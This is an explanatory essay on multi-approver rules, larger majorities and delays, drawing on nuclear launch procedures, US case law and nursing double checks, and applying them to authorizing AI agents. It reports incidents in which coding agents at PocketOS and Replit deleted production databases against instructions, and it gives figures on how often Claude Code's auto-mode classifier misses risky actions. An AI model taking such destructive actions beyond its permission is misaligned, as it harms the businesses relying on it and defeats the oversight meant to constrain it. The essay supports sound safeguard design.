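# Heightened procedures for grave actions: several approvers, larger majorities and delays, and their use for AI agents

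## Permission, a harder procedure and prohibition

A heightened procedure is a rule that makes a grave action harder to authorize than an ordinary one, by requiring more people, a larger majority or more time. Companies use such rules for large payments, legislatures for constitutional amendments, and armed forces for launching nuclear weapons. These actions are too dangerous to allow on one person's word, but they are sometimes right, so banning them would also do harm. Companies now face the same choice over AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software.

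Suppose one engineer tells a company's AI agent to delete the production database, which holds the live records the business runs on, and every backup. Nobody could then restore the data. The engineer may have a good reason, such as the company winding up or a court ordering it to destroy the records. But the engineer might also have confused production with a test copy or be leaving with a grudge, or a stranger might have stolen the engineer's account. The message could be identical in every case. Agents have already done this kind of damage without any such order. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent misread a routine task and wiped the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage.

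The company could give its agent any of four rules about such a deletion:

1. The agent may infer permission from a general task. An instruction to cut storage costs might be enough, though nobody mentioned deleting anything.
2. The agent needs one explicit instruction to delete these data.
3. The agent needs the explicit instruction and also a second person's agreement, or a day's wait.
4. No one can authorize the deletion, whatever their rank and however many of them agree.

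The engineer's message is enough under rules 1 and 2. Under rule 3 it starts a process, and under rule 4 it changes nothing. Rule 2 is a *clear-statement rule*, which means that nobody may infer an unusual power from general words, but one explicit instruction can grant it. Rule 3 is a heightened procedure. Rule 4 is a *non-delegable limit*, which no instruction or procedure can lift. Each successive rule should lead to fewer *false authorizations* (approvals of actions that someone should have refused) and more *false refusals* (where the agent turns down something it should have done). The right balance depends largely on how much harm each kind of error does.

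### Whose instruction, and how sweeping an action

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions give it authority. In the example the company is the ultimate principal, and the engineer can give orders only as far as the company allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for five layers that run from the human user and the firm deploying the agent down to the agent, its sub-agents and its tools. It adds the useful condition that authority should only shrink on the way down. An engineer without the power to destroy backups cannot give it to an agent, and the agent cannot give it to a sub-agent.

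A *sweeping action* is one whose effects are very wide, very costly or impossible to undo. The type of command is a poor guide to whether an action is sweeping, since the same command can delete a scratch file or a company's whole memory. An Alabama court faced the same difficulty in 1857, in a case Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The town of Cahaba had the power to license liquor sellers and set the license fee at $1,000. The court held that so high a fee amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly authorize. The UT Austin computer science lecture *Authorization you build* also sorts agents' actions by consequence and reversibility. Reading logs needs no approval, sending an email needs one person's approval of that exact email, and deleting data needs two people's approval or an emergency override.

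The category of actions that need a second signature has to stay small. If the company requires one for every file deletion, approvers will develop *approval fatigue*, a decline in attention from having to approve many requests, and their signatures will give little protection when a deletion matters.

### Inferred permission and the clear-statement rule

Coding agents work largely by inference, because people seldom spell out what they want left alone. In explaining its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling effects on the world. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the danger as a problem of authorization, not capability, because an agent can finish the task and still do damage through steps that were reasonable for the goal but that the user never approved.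 *SNARE* (2026) sorts the user's consent in test scenarios of this kind into silent, explicitly given and explicitly denied. When the user is silent, an agent that works by inference may assume consent to a step that serves the goal, while an agent under a clear-statement rule must treat the step as not permitted.

Courts faced the same problem with human agents long ago. Joshua Robe argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Robe on Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026), that the common law let people delegate incidental powers by implication but required express words for weightier ones. Gorsuch's opinion in *Learning Resources* gives examples. In an 1827 case, a man had empowered an agent to act "generally for him and in his name", but an English court held that the agent could not accept debts on his behalf because the document did not expressly allow it.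 In 1841 another court refused to let the manager of a mine borrow on the owner's credit, even to meet a sudden emergency. The 1841 case is closely relevant to software agents, because an agent can easily treat a failing task as grounds for a drastic step.

The best-known clear-statement rule is the US major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim a power of vast economic and political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization" for it. Three of the six justices who held President Trump's emergency tariffs unlawful in February 2026 relied on the doctrine, because the statute let the President "regulate" imports but did not mention tariffs. In a November 2026 stay ruling, *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church*, the Supreme Court treated the doctrine as a canon for reading statutes and rejected the idea of a "constitutional" major-questions claim.

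The justices disagree about how strict such a rule should be, and a company has to settle the same point for its agent. In *Learning Resources*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats the doctrine as ordinary reading in context. On her view, a sensible reader would not expect Congress to give away a large power in vague words, but clues short of an express grant can be enough. She understands Gorsuch to require that Congress always speak precisely to the power in question. If the engineer had written "shut down everything in this account, we close on Friday", and the account held the database and its backups, an agent following Barrett's approach might fairly conclude that the engineer meant them too. On the stricter approach, it would stop and ask. Barrett's main objection to strictness is that judges have doubtful authority to impose it on Congress, which does not apply to a company writing a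 rule for its own agent.

The rule matters only where an ordinary reading would have allowed the action. Ronald Levin, in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), finds no sign that Chief Justice Roberts would have read the tariff statute differently without the doctrine. The rule also gives no protection once there is a clear statement. The engineer in the original example named the database and the backups, so the rule would not stop the order even if it were mistaken, malicious or forged.

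### More people, a larger share, more time

A company that wants more approvers can adopt a *k-of-n rule*, under which at least *k* of *n* named approvers must agree before the action can happen. The familiar two-person rule has *k* = 2. To push a bad deletion through, somebody must deceive, bribe or threaten *k* approvers. To block a deletion, *n* − *k* + 1 approvers must withhold consent, so the procedure still works with up to *n* − *k* absent. If there are only two approvers and both must agree, one absence blocks the action. Requiring two of five allows for three absences, but an attacker can then target the weakest two. The company must also decide whether the engineer who requests the action counts as one of the *k*.

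The US standards institute NIST has a control for almost exactly this case. *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, as published on myctrl.tools, requires two qualified people for the destruction of backup information. Both should have the expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policies. The control also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

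A rule can require a larger share of a voting body to approve an action. On a board of seven, a simple majority takes four members and a two-thirds majority takes five. The higher threshold protects the members, and those they represent, against a narrow or passing majority that has captured the body. Which action the threshold applies to matters as much as its height, because a high threshold only for reversal leaves a sweeping action easy to take and hard to undo. As Roberts described the government's reading of the tariff statute, a President could declare an emergency alone and then impose unlimited tariffs, while Congress could end that emergency only with a veto-proof majority.

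Delays take two forms. A *cooling-off period* lets the person who decided think again. A *timelock* is a delay between approval and execution, enforced by the technology itself, during which other people can object or leave. A day's wait before the deletion could be either, depending on whether anyone except the engineer hears about it.

These devices protect unevenly against the things that can go wrong:

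- Error. A colleague who looks at the exact target will often notice that the engineer named the wrong database. This works best with *independent approvers*, whose errors are statistically unrelated because they do not share the same information, pressures or tools. If both people read the same mislabelled dashboard, the company has a *common-cause failure*, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Delay helps only if somebody looks again.
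- Malice. A second approver forces a saboteur to find an accomplice or to fool someone. A patient saboteur can simply sit out a day's wait, unless the system notifies people who can cancel.
- Coercion. Someone threatening the engineer must also reach the second approver, or keep the threat up for the whole day.
- Haste. Delay is the natural remedy. A second approver on the same emergency call may be in just as much of a hurry.
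- A forged instruction. A second person with a separate account blocks an intruder who has stolen only one. With a delay and a notice, the real engineer can discover an order they never gave.

Larger majorities are slower and clumsier against most of these, and few firms would convene a board to check for typing errors. They work best when the people voting want different things. Gorsuch praises legislation in these terms in *Learning Resources*, saying that it draws on more than "one faction or man" and that in it "deliberation tempers impulse".

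A clear-statement rule and a heightened procedure also work well together. Roberts observed that when Congress has given Presidents tariff powers, it has used explicit words such as "duty" and added conditions. One statute limits a surcharge to 15% and 150 days. Another requires the International Trade Commission to investigate, hold public hearings and issue a report before the President can act.

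### Neighbouring arrangements

Stronger proof of identity is the measure people most easily mistake for a heightened procedure. The company could make the engineer use a fingerprint and a hardware key, which would help against forgery but not against a genuine engineer who is wrong, angry or under threat. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which settles whether the request is allowed. An emergency override of the kind UT Austin's lecture describes is not a heightened procedure either. It adds stronger identification, logging and a later review, which can deter misuse but on their own still let one person act at once.

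Consultation without a veto also leaves one person in charge. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, propose that a US president should, if time permits, confer with at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before ordering a nuclear strike. These advisers could argue, and the conversation would take time, so the proposal would have some of the effect of a delay. But the president could still give the order even if all of them objected.

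Referring a decision to a single superior changes who makes it but not how many people must agree. If the engineer's manager can order the deletion alone, one mistake or one stolen account is still enough to cause it. Referral does help if the manager knows more about the business. If the company requires both the engineer and the manager to agree, it has a two-of-two rule, although a junior engineer who defers to the manager is hardly an independent approver.

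### Authority and ability

All four rules concern what the agent *may* do, not what it *can* do, and many failures happen where the two differ. Lewis and Tertrais write that "authority is not the same thing as ability," treating authority as a legal or political concept and ability as a physical one. In most nuclear-armed states a leader has the authority to order a launch, while people of much lower rank have the physical means to carry it out. The two-person rule for launch keys divides that ability among several people without changing the leader's authority.

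A software company can easily forbid an agent to do something but leave it able to do it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had forbidden changes. But as UT Austin's lecture points out, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent held a working credential for both the development and live systems. A clear-statement rule can fail in the same way. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes what is apparently the PocketOS deletion, and reports that the agent had instructions to run no destructive command unless someone explicitly asked for it. A heightened procedure that exists only in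 the agent's instructions can fail this way too, because an agent whose own credential can delete everything can do so without a second person's consent.

Conversely, somebody with full authority can lack the ability to act. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a lock for backups that comes in two modes. In governance mode, users with sufficient privileges can remove the lock. In compliance mode, once a grace period has ended, neither the customer's most powerful account nor AWS can delete a backup before its retention period runs out. This is close to a non-delegable limit, enforced by software rather than by policy, and a customer who sets the retention period to "Always" must keep and pay for the backups indefinitely. AWS therefore requires a heightened procedure before the limit takes effect, a grace period of at least 72 hours during which the customer can still remove the lock.

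A customer can get around even this limit by closing the whole account. AWS then suspends the account for 90 days with the backups intact, and after that deletes them even if they are locked. The prohibition therefore amounts to a 90-day delay for anyone willing to give up the account.

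## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

Under the two-person rule, no officer at the controls of a US nuclear missile has enough of the codes, keys and equipment to launch it alone. By 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, required two people for almost any operation involving nuclear weapons. The rule applies twice to launching the Minuteman, a land-based missile whose third version is still in service.

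### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Minuteman missiles stand in unattended silos, in squadrons of 50. Each squadron has five underground launch control centers, and two officers staff each of them. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an order from the president down to these crews. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes what happened inside one control center that is now a historic site. The main steps are these:

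1. The Pentagon's command center turns the president's order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. The two officers in each control center open a safe with two padlocks, one for each of them. They compare the codes on a sealed card with the codes in the message. If these match, the order is genuine.
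3. They enter the strike plan and unlock, or "enable", the missiles. An Air Force code controller quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares this to cocking a pistol.
4. Each officer puts a key into a separate console, and they turn the keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both.
5. The key turn sends one launch vote to the missiles. Nothing launches until a second vote arrives, from another control center or from an airborne command post.

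Each crew therefore works under a 2-of-2 rule, inside a 2-of-5 rule for the squadron, so a launch from underground takes at least four officers. Knight-Boyle observes that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But if just four officers refused, each in a different crew, only one vote could come from underground and the other would have to come from the aircraft. According to Wiese, the aircraft can also launch the missiles by radio if all the underground crews are compromised.

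### Inhibiting a launch

A crew can also send an inhibit command, which suspends a launch that another crew has begun. The Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) gives the reasoning. Two officers in one control center might send a launch vote through error, confusion or disloyalty, so the other crews need a way to suspend the launch. But an enemy agent in a crew could use the same command to stop a launch that the president had ordered. The designers therefore let a second crew's launch vote start the countdown regardless of any inhibit command.

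The Minuteman designers were unwilling to risk many false refusals because they thought an enemy who expected the missiles to stay in their silos might be more inclined to attack. In the early system, a squadron that had lost all but one of its crews could still launch. A single launch vote would take effect after six hours unless another surviving crew inhibited it.

The early inhibit command also had a flaw. It suspended the first launch vote without cancelling it, so one more vote from a different crew would launch the missiles. This in effect lowered the threshold from two votes to one while every crew was tense and waiting for an order. The reviewers wrote that the officers would be "quite trigger happy". The missiles stayed one vote from launch until somebody visited every silo to reset them, and some crews might not have known. The reviewers wanted the missiles to reset themselves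 after a short delay, and an indicator in each control center to warn the crews in the meantime. Any k-of-n rule can have this problem if old approvals stay valid after someone objects.

### The Fletcher Committee

These reviewers were a committee under James Fletcher, which reported in September 1961, less than a year before the first missiles were due to go on alert. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had raised Minuteman's safety with the Air Force that July. Official estimates put the chance of an accidental launch extremely low. The committee had little faith in them because it thought the chance that engineers had missed the worst way the system could fail was much higher.

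The committee was equally doubtful about calculations that assume people fail independently, since officers in similar surroundings may go wrong together. It had no systematic data on this, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also worried about the job itself, because a professional officer would spend years waiting to turn a switch and would do the job well by doing nothing.

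The committee mainly recommended a launch-enable system, separate from the network that carried launch commands. Each missile would stay disabled until an officer switched it on over a different set of signals, so a fault or forged message in the command network could not launch a missile by itself. The committee also asked for consistent two-person handling of the codes, from manufacture to maintenance, and for a simple barrier in each control center to block the two officers' view of each other during a launch. The barrier was meant to prevent one officer from coercing the other, which would weaken the two-person check.

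The committee doubted that two people were enough, because one squadron could launch 50 missiles at once. It called the two-person standard a "rule of thumb" and suggested requiring more than two people. It also asked the Air Force to investigate how much safety each additional person would add, including people at other locations.

The committee also considered posting an officer beside every silo with a switch that cut the power to the missile's firing circuits. The Air Force's missile division replied that this would double the operating cost over five years, and that each officer would need a shelter as strong as the silo. The division also argued that people would relax their other precautions if they knew someone was standing by with a switch. The committee thought training could deal with the last objection, but accepted a compromise that put the enable switches in the existing control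 centers. It acknowledged that this put the second safeguard in the same room as the first.

The engineering subcommittee compared five designs. Two of them, SIN-Two and SIN-Six, had the separate enable system and differed only in how many targets each missile could store.

| Design | Main features | Safety before a conflict | Choice of which missiles to launch after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
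| Minuteman-A | The existing design | Unsatisfactory against accidental launch of one missile, marginal against unauthorized launch | Unsatisfactory |
| Boeing/Bower | Six targets per missile, single-missile launches, status reports to every control center | About the same as Minuteman-A | Satisfactory |
| SIN-Two | Separate enable system, two targets per missile | Satisfactory against accident, slightly better than marginal against unauthorized launch | Marginal |
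| SIN-Six | Separate enable system, six targets per missile | Same as SIN-Two | Marginal |
| STL #4 | Two sets of targets, 64 launch combinations | About the same as Minuteman-A | Satisfactory |

The safest designs were the slowest to react, because officers first had to open a safe and set switches. They also depended on the control centers surviving and cooperating. If an attack destroyed one center, nobody could hold back its ten missiles individually. The subcommittee still recommended SIN-Six for immediate use, partly because the Air Force could install it early and cheaply. It proposed an entirely new command system for later missiles, and found none of the five designs fully satisfactory against a well-equipped team of spies.

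### Coded locks, and "always" against "never"

On its own, a two-person rule fails if both officers agree to misuse a weapon or one overpowers the other. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code, which the people guarding the weapon do not normally have. In 1960 a visiting congressional committee found US bombs loaded on allied aircraft in Europe with a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

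Missile submarines got a comparable device much later. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, the captain and three other officers, but Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 a crew that had lost contact with the national leadership still had the technical ability to fire. A coded lock in effect adds an approver off the submarine, which matters more than adding another on board because someone at a distant command center doesn't share the crew's quarters, rumors or fear.

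Codes can also make a legitimate launch fail, since they can arrive late, be lost or be destroyed along with the people who hold them. Nuclear planners call this the always/never problem, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. The Air Force officers whom Wiese quotes call the first requirement positive control and the second nuclear surety. The Fletcher subcommittee made the same point when it wrote of the "unsafety" of an oversafe system. A country with no missiles cannot launch one by accident, but the subcommittee thought it would be in the weakest military position of all.

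The designers of the enable system chose "always", so a missile would become enabled if something cut the cable between its silo and a control center. With a safe default, one explosion could have disabled ten missiles. An enabled missile still needed launch votes, so a cut cable removed only one safeguard. According to Wiese, the Air Force's screening program for people who work with nuclear weapons is meant to weed out both those who might launch without an order and those who might not turn the key when ordered.

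Commanders have sometimes resisted locks on nuclear weapons for fear of delay. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' unlocking codes set to all zeros into the 1970s so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Presidents also gave up some control to ensure that nuclear weapons could "always" be used when needed. Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time or means to reach him. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whichever country was responsible. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise these orders, and he did. Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal grant of advance authority apparently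 ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

### When the rule lapsed

The Fletcher Committee found that Minuteman crews and maintenance teams handled codes differently, and that during maintenance one person working alone could reach equipment that held launch codes. A strict rule in the control center gave little protection if the same codes were available at the silo. The committee wanted several guards to accompany every maintenance team, so that misuse would take at least three people, and wanted the equipment to erase its codes as soon as anyone opened it. It also warned that major weapons accidents had most often happened during tests and exercises, when people had switched off some of the safeguards.

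A later lapse involved many more people. In 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and its crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody realized for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing. Several people along the way should have checked the missiles but did not do so properly. They all believed that the missiles carried no warheads, so this was a common-cause failure, and another checker with the same belief would probably have missed the warheads too.

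### One person at the top

All these checks apply after the president has decided, and nobody else has to agree with the decision. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the launch system, "It's not designed to debate the decision." The crews can establish that an order is authentic, but they have no way to tell whether it is wise or even lawful, since the message doesn't include the president's reasons. Similarly, the president's code card only proves to the command center that the caller is the president.

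The president's power to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that a third bomb was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman later said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In 1948 the National Security Council made presidential control formal policy. The main argument for it today is speed. Knight-Boyle reports estimates that a president who learns of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide, and that Minuteman missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch, could leave their silos two minutes after an order.

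Some informal checks remain. Kehler says officers in the command center would ask questions about an unexpected order and call in senior advisers. They must refuse an unlawful order, but officers usually presume that an order from the president is legal, and the president has wide latitude in a war. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but that there is not much protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

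Two senior officials have tried to act as a second approver without legal authority. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any such order near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no duty to comply with either request. Such a safeguard depends on who holds office and on whether officers are willing to delay an order that may be legal.

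### Proposals for a second approver

Two bills introduced in 2025 would keep the president from launching a nuclear first strike alone. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which the Council for a Livable World lists as H.R. 669 and S. 192, would require authorization from Congress. *First Use Nuclear Strike Amendment 2025* (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025) argues on constitutional grounds that a first strike is a major act of war and therefore unlawful unless Congress has declared war. The Nuclear First Strike Security Act would require the defense secretary to certify that the order is valid and legal, with exceptions for a nuclear attack, a declared war and a launch on warning, according to *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (Office of Rep. Vasquez). The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had earlier proposed that, except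 under enemy attack, the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal.

Critics reply that requiring a second approver would slow a launch and weaken deterrence. An enemy might strike first if it believed that the Americans would still be arguing when its missiles landed. The second official might also be dead, out of reach or opposed to the strike. This objection is serious for a rule that covers retaliation, but much weaker for a rule that covers first strikes. Kehler and the political scientist Peter Feaver say that a president who orders a strike without an incoming attack faces no such deadline, and the exceptions cover cases that must be decided within minutes. Betts and Waxman also let each official name a substitute, which reduces the risk that one absence would block a strike.

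The exceptions create their own problems. Officials might lose time disputing whether an attack is imminent, and an exception for declared wars does not cover the case that worries Weaver most. In the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters, who sponsored the certification bill, accepts as equally valid the objections that the bill ties a president's hands and that the exception for launch on warning weakens it.

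Choosing the second person is just as hard. The president appoints the defense secretary and can dismiss one who refuses, so the secretary would hardly be independent. Members of Congress are more independent, but they are slower to assemble and harder to consult in secret. Knight-Boyle also doubts that a veto for an unelected official would survive a constitutional challenge, since the president is commander-in-chief. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes, where a few hours' delay would usually do little harm and a mistaken launch could kill millions.

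Another approach is to give the president more time to decide. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody has to launch them on a warning that may be false. Weaver answers that missiles taken off alert may not restart reliably, and that both sides might race to put theirs back on alert in a crisis.

The war with Iran, which began with US strikes in February 2026, made the subject urgent. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, a legal commentary published by Executive Functions that March, noted that Defense Department reports from 2013 and 2024 both affirm the president's sole authority. It also quoted Trump's answer when a reporter asked what limited his global powers: "My own morality. My own mind." In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned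 that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

In June, both chambers of Congress approved directing the president to withdraw US forces from the wider war with Iran, the first time they had done so since the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). But the vote came almost four months after the first strikes, and a nuclear order takes minutes. Meanwhile, senior official Elbridge Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). At the end of October, more than 200 groups were still asking Congress to intervene (Common Dreams, 2026, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*).

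### Britain

In 1950 British Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked President Truman for a written promise to consult Britain before using American nuclear weapons, and Truman refused. A 1958 agreement set out how the two governments would reach a joint decision, but the duty to consult still depended on the circumstances at the time. Britain had more control over the American Thor missiles it hosted from the late 1950s, because a launch needed two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American.

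In Britain, too, only one person, the prime minister, can authorize the use of the country's own nuclear weapons. Several people on a British missile submarine must cooperate to launch, but by published accounts they don't need a code from shore. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Britain has therefore given more weight to "always" than the United States, which fitted coded devices to its submarine missiles.

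Britain's example also weakens the argument from speed. Britain has no land-based missiles to lose, and a submarine hidden at sea can wait, so a prime minister would rarely have to decide within ten minutes. There would usually be time to get a second person's agreement, but British procedure does not require it.

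## How much a second approver adds

The Fletcher Committee asked the Air Force how much safety each additional person would add to a missile launch. If approvers make their mistakes independently, a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose each of *n* approvers has the same probability *p* of approving a request, and the rule requires at least *k* approvals. The probability that the request goes through is

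P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = k to i = n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i people approve.

Suppose each approver independently approves 10% of bad requests and 95% of good ones. Under a 2-of-2 rule, a bad request succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and a good one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Adding the second approver cuts false authorizations from 10% to 1% but nearly doubles false refusals, from 5% to 9.75%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a bad request succeeds if exactly two people approve it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or if all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation for good requests gives 99.3%. A 2-of-3 rule therefore produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single approver.

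Whether 2-of-2 is worth its extra refusals depends on how common bad requests are and how much harm they do. Suppose a company receives 1,000 deletion requests and ten of them are bad. Compared with a single approver, a 2-of-2 rule prevents 0.9 bad deletions on average and blocks 47 more good ones. The 2-of-2 rule is better if a bad deletion does more than about 52 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Deleting a production database and all its backups could easily be that much worse, since an engineer whose request is refused can usually explain and ask again. 2-of-2 is better than 2-of-3 only if a bad deletion does more than about 500 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

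If a requester can take a bad request to a new pair of approvers after every refusal, it has a 9.6% chance of being approved within ten attempts, almost as high as in one attempt with a single approver. Later approvers therefore need to know about earlier refusals.

### Shared mistakes

These figures all assume that the approvers judge independently. Suppose that 30% of the time they share one judgement, perhaps because one copies the other or because everyone reads the same mislabelled dashboard, and the rest of the time they judge separately. A 2-of-2 rule then lets through 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7% of bad requests, nearly four times the 1% it lets through when the approvers are always independent.

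| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent | Good requests approved, independent | Bad requests approved, 30% shared | Good requests approved, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 90.3% | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 99.3% | 5.0% | 98.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 88.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 99.9% | 3.6% | 98.4% |

With independent approvers, going from 2-of-2 to 3-of-3 cuts false authorizations by a factor of ten. With 30% sharing, the third approver hardly helps. Even a hundred approvers who all had to agree would falsely authorize 3%, because they would share a wrong judgement that often. The company would do better to keep two approvers and halve the sharing to 15%, which would lower the rate to about 2.4%.

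The 30% is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary widely between organizations. For the airmen who all believed that their missiles carried no warheads, it was close to 100%. An attacker can also cause a common-cause failure on purpose, as thieves have done by showing every signer of a multi-signature cryptocurrency wallet the same false transaction.

### Committees and hierarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways of organizing people who evaluate projects and sometimes misjudge them. Suppose each evaluator approves a given project with probability p, independently of the other. In a *hierarchy* of two, the project goes ahead only if both approve it, which happens with probability p². In a *polyarchy*, either can approve it alone, so it goes ahead with probability 2p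 − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive for good and bad projects alike, so a polyarchy accepts more of both.

Let *a* be the share of good projects, G the gain from accepting a good one and L the loss from accepting a bad one. Let p₁ and p₂ be an evaluator's chances of approving a good and a bad project. The polyarchy does better when

a · G · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) · L · p₂(1 − p₂)

With the approvers above and 1% bad requests, the two sides are equal when L is about 52 times G. Below that ratio, either approver should be able to go ahead alone, and above it both should have to agree. This is a good argument against using the same approval rule across a whole company, since the harm from a mistaken command can vary by much more than a factor of 52.

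In a 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz extended the model to committees of any size and approval threshold. The worse the mix of proposals, the higher the threshold should be. They also counted the work of evaluation, since every committee member evaluates every proposal, while the second person in a hierarchy sees only those the first has approved. Reviewing in sequence saves little time when most proposals are good, and it has a drawback that the model leaves out, which is that the second person already knows a colleague said yes.

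Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a language model decides whether to block the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast filter checks each of these actions first, and a slower reasoning step reviews only those the filter flags. Either stage can let an action through, so this is a polyarchy. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. That trade-off may be reasonable for an agent that runs hundreds of harmless commands a day, but a company guarding its backups would want to require approval from both stages.

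### When extra people make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason is that an extra guard may be a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor and one traitor is enough to cause a disaster, ten guards bring the risk to nearly 10%. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her.

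This applies less to approvers than to guards, because under a 2-of-2 rule one traitor cannot authorize anything alone. But it applies to passwords, secret plans and anything else the company gives approvers for the job, because any one approver can leak those. It is also a reason to keep *n* small, since a rule that any two of ten people can approve a deletion gives a saboteur 45 possible pairs to try.

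Sagan's other reasons are about how people behave when they have a backup. They may put in less effort because they expect somebody else to catch the problem, which psychologists call *social loafing*. The whole organization may also take bigger risks because it feels safer. The Air Force's missile division had made much the same point in 1961, when it argued against posting officers with cut-off switches beside the silos.

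Loafing has to be quite severe before two approvers become worse than one. If one person alone lets through 10% of bad requests, two independent people do worse only if each lets through more than about 32% (the square root of 10%), which is more than three times as many. Sagan showed that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Nurses checking each other's work

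Hospitals have tested two-person checks more than almost anyone else. Many require a second nurse to verify a drug and its dose before the first nurse gives it to a patient. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

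Simulations give clearer results because the researchers know which errors they planted. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs identified the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The second check helped a good deal, but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the errors.

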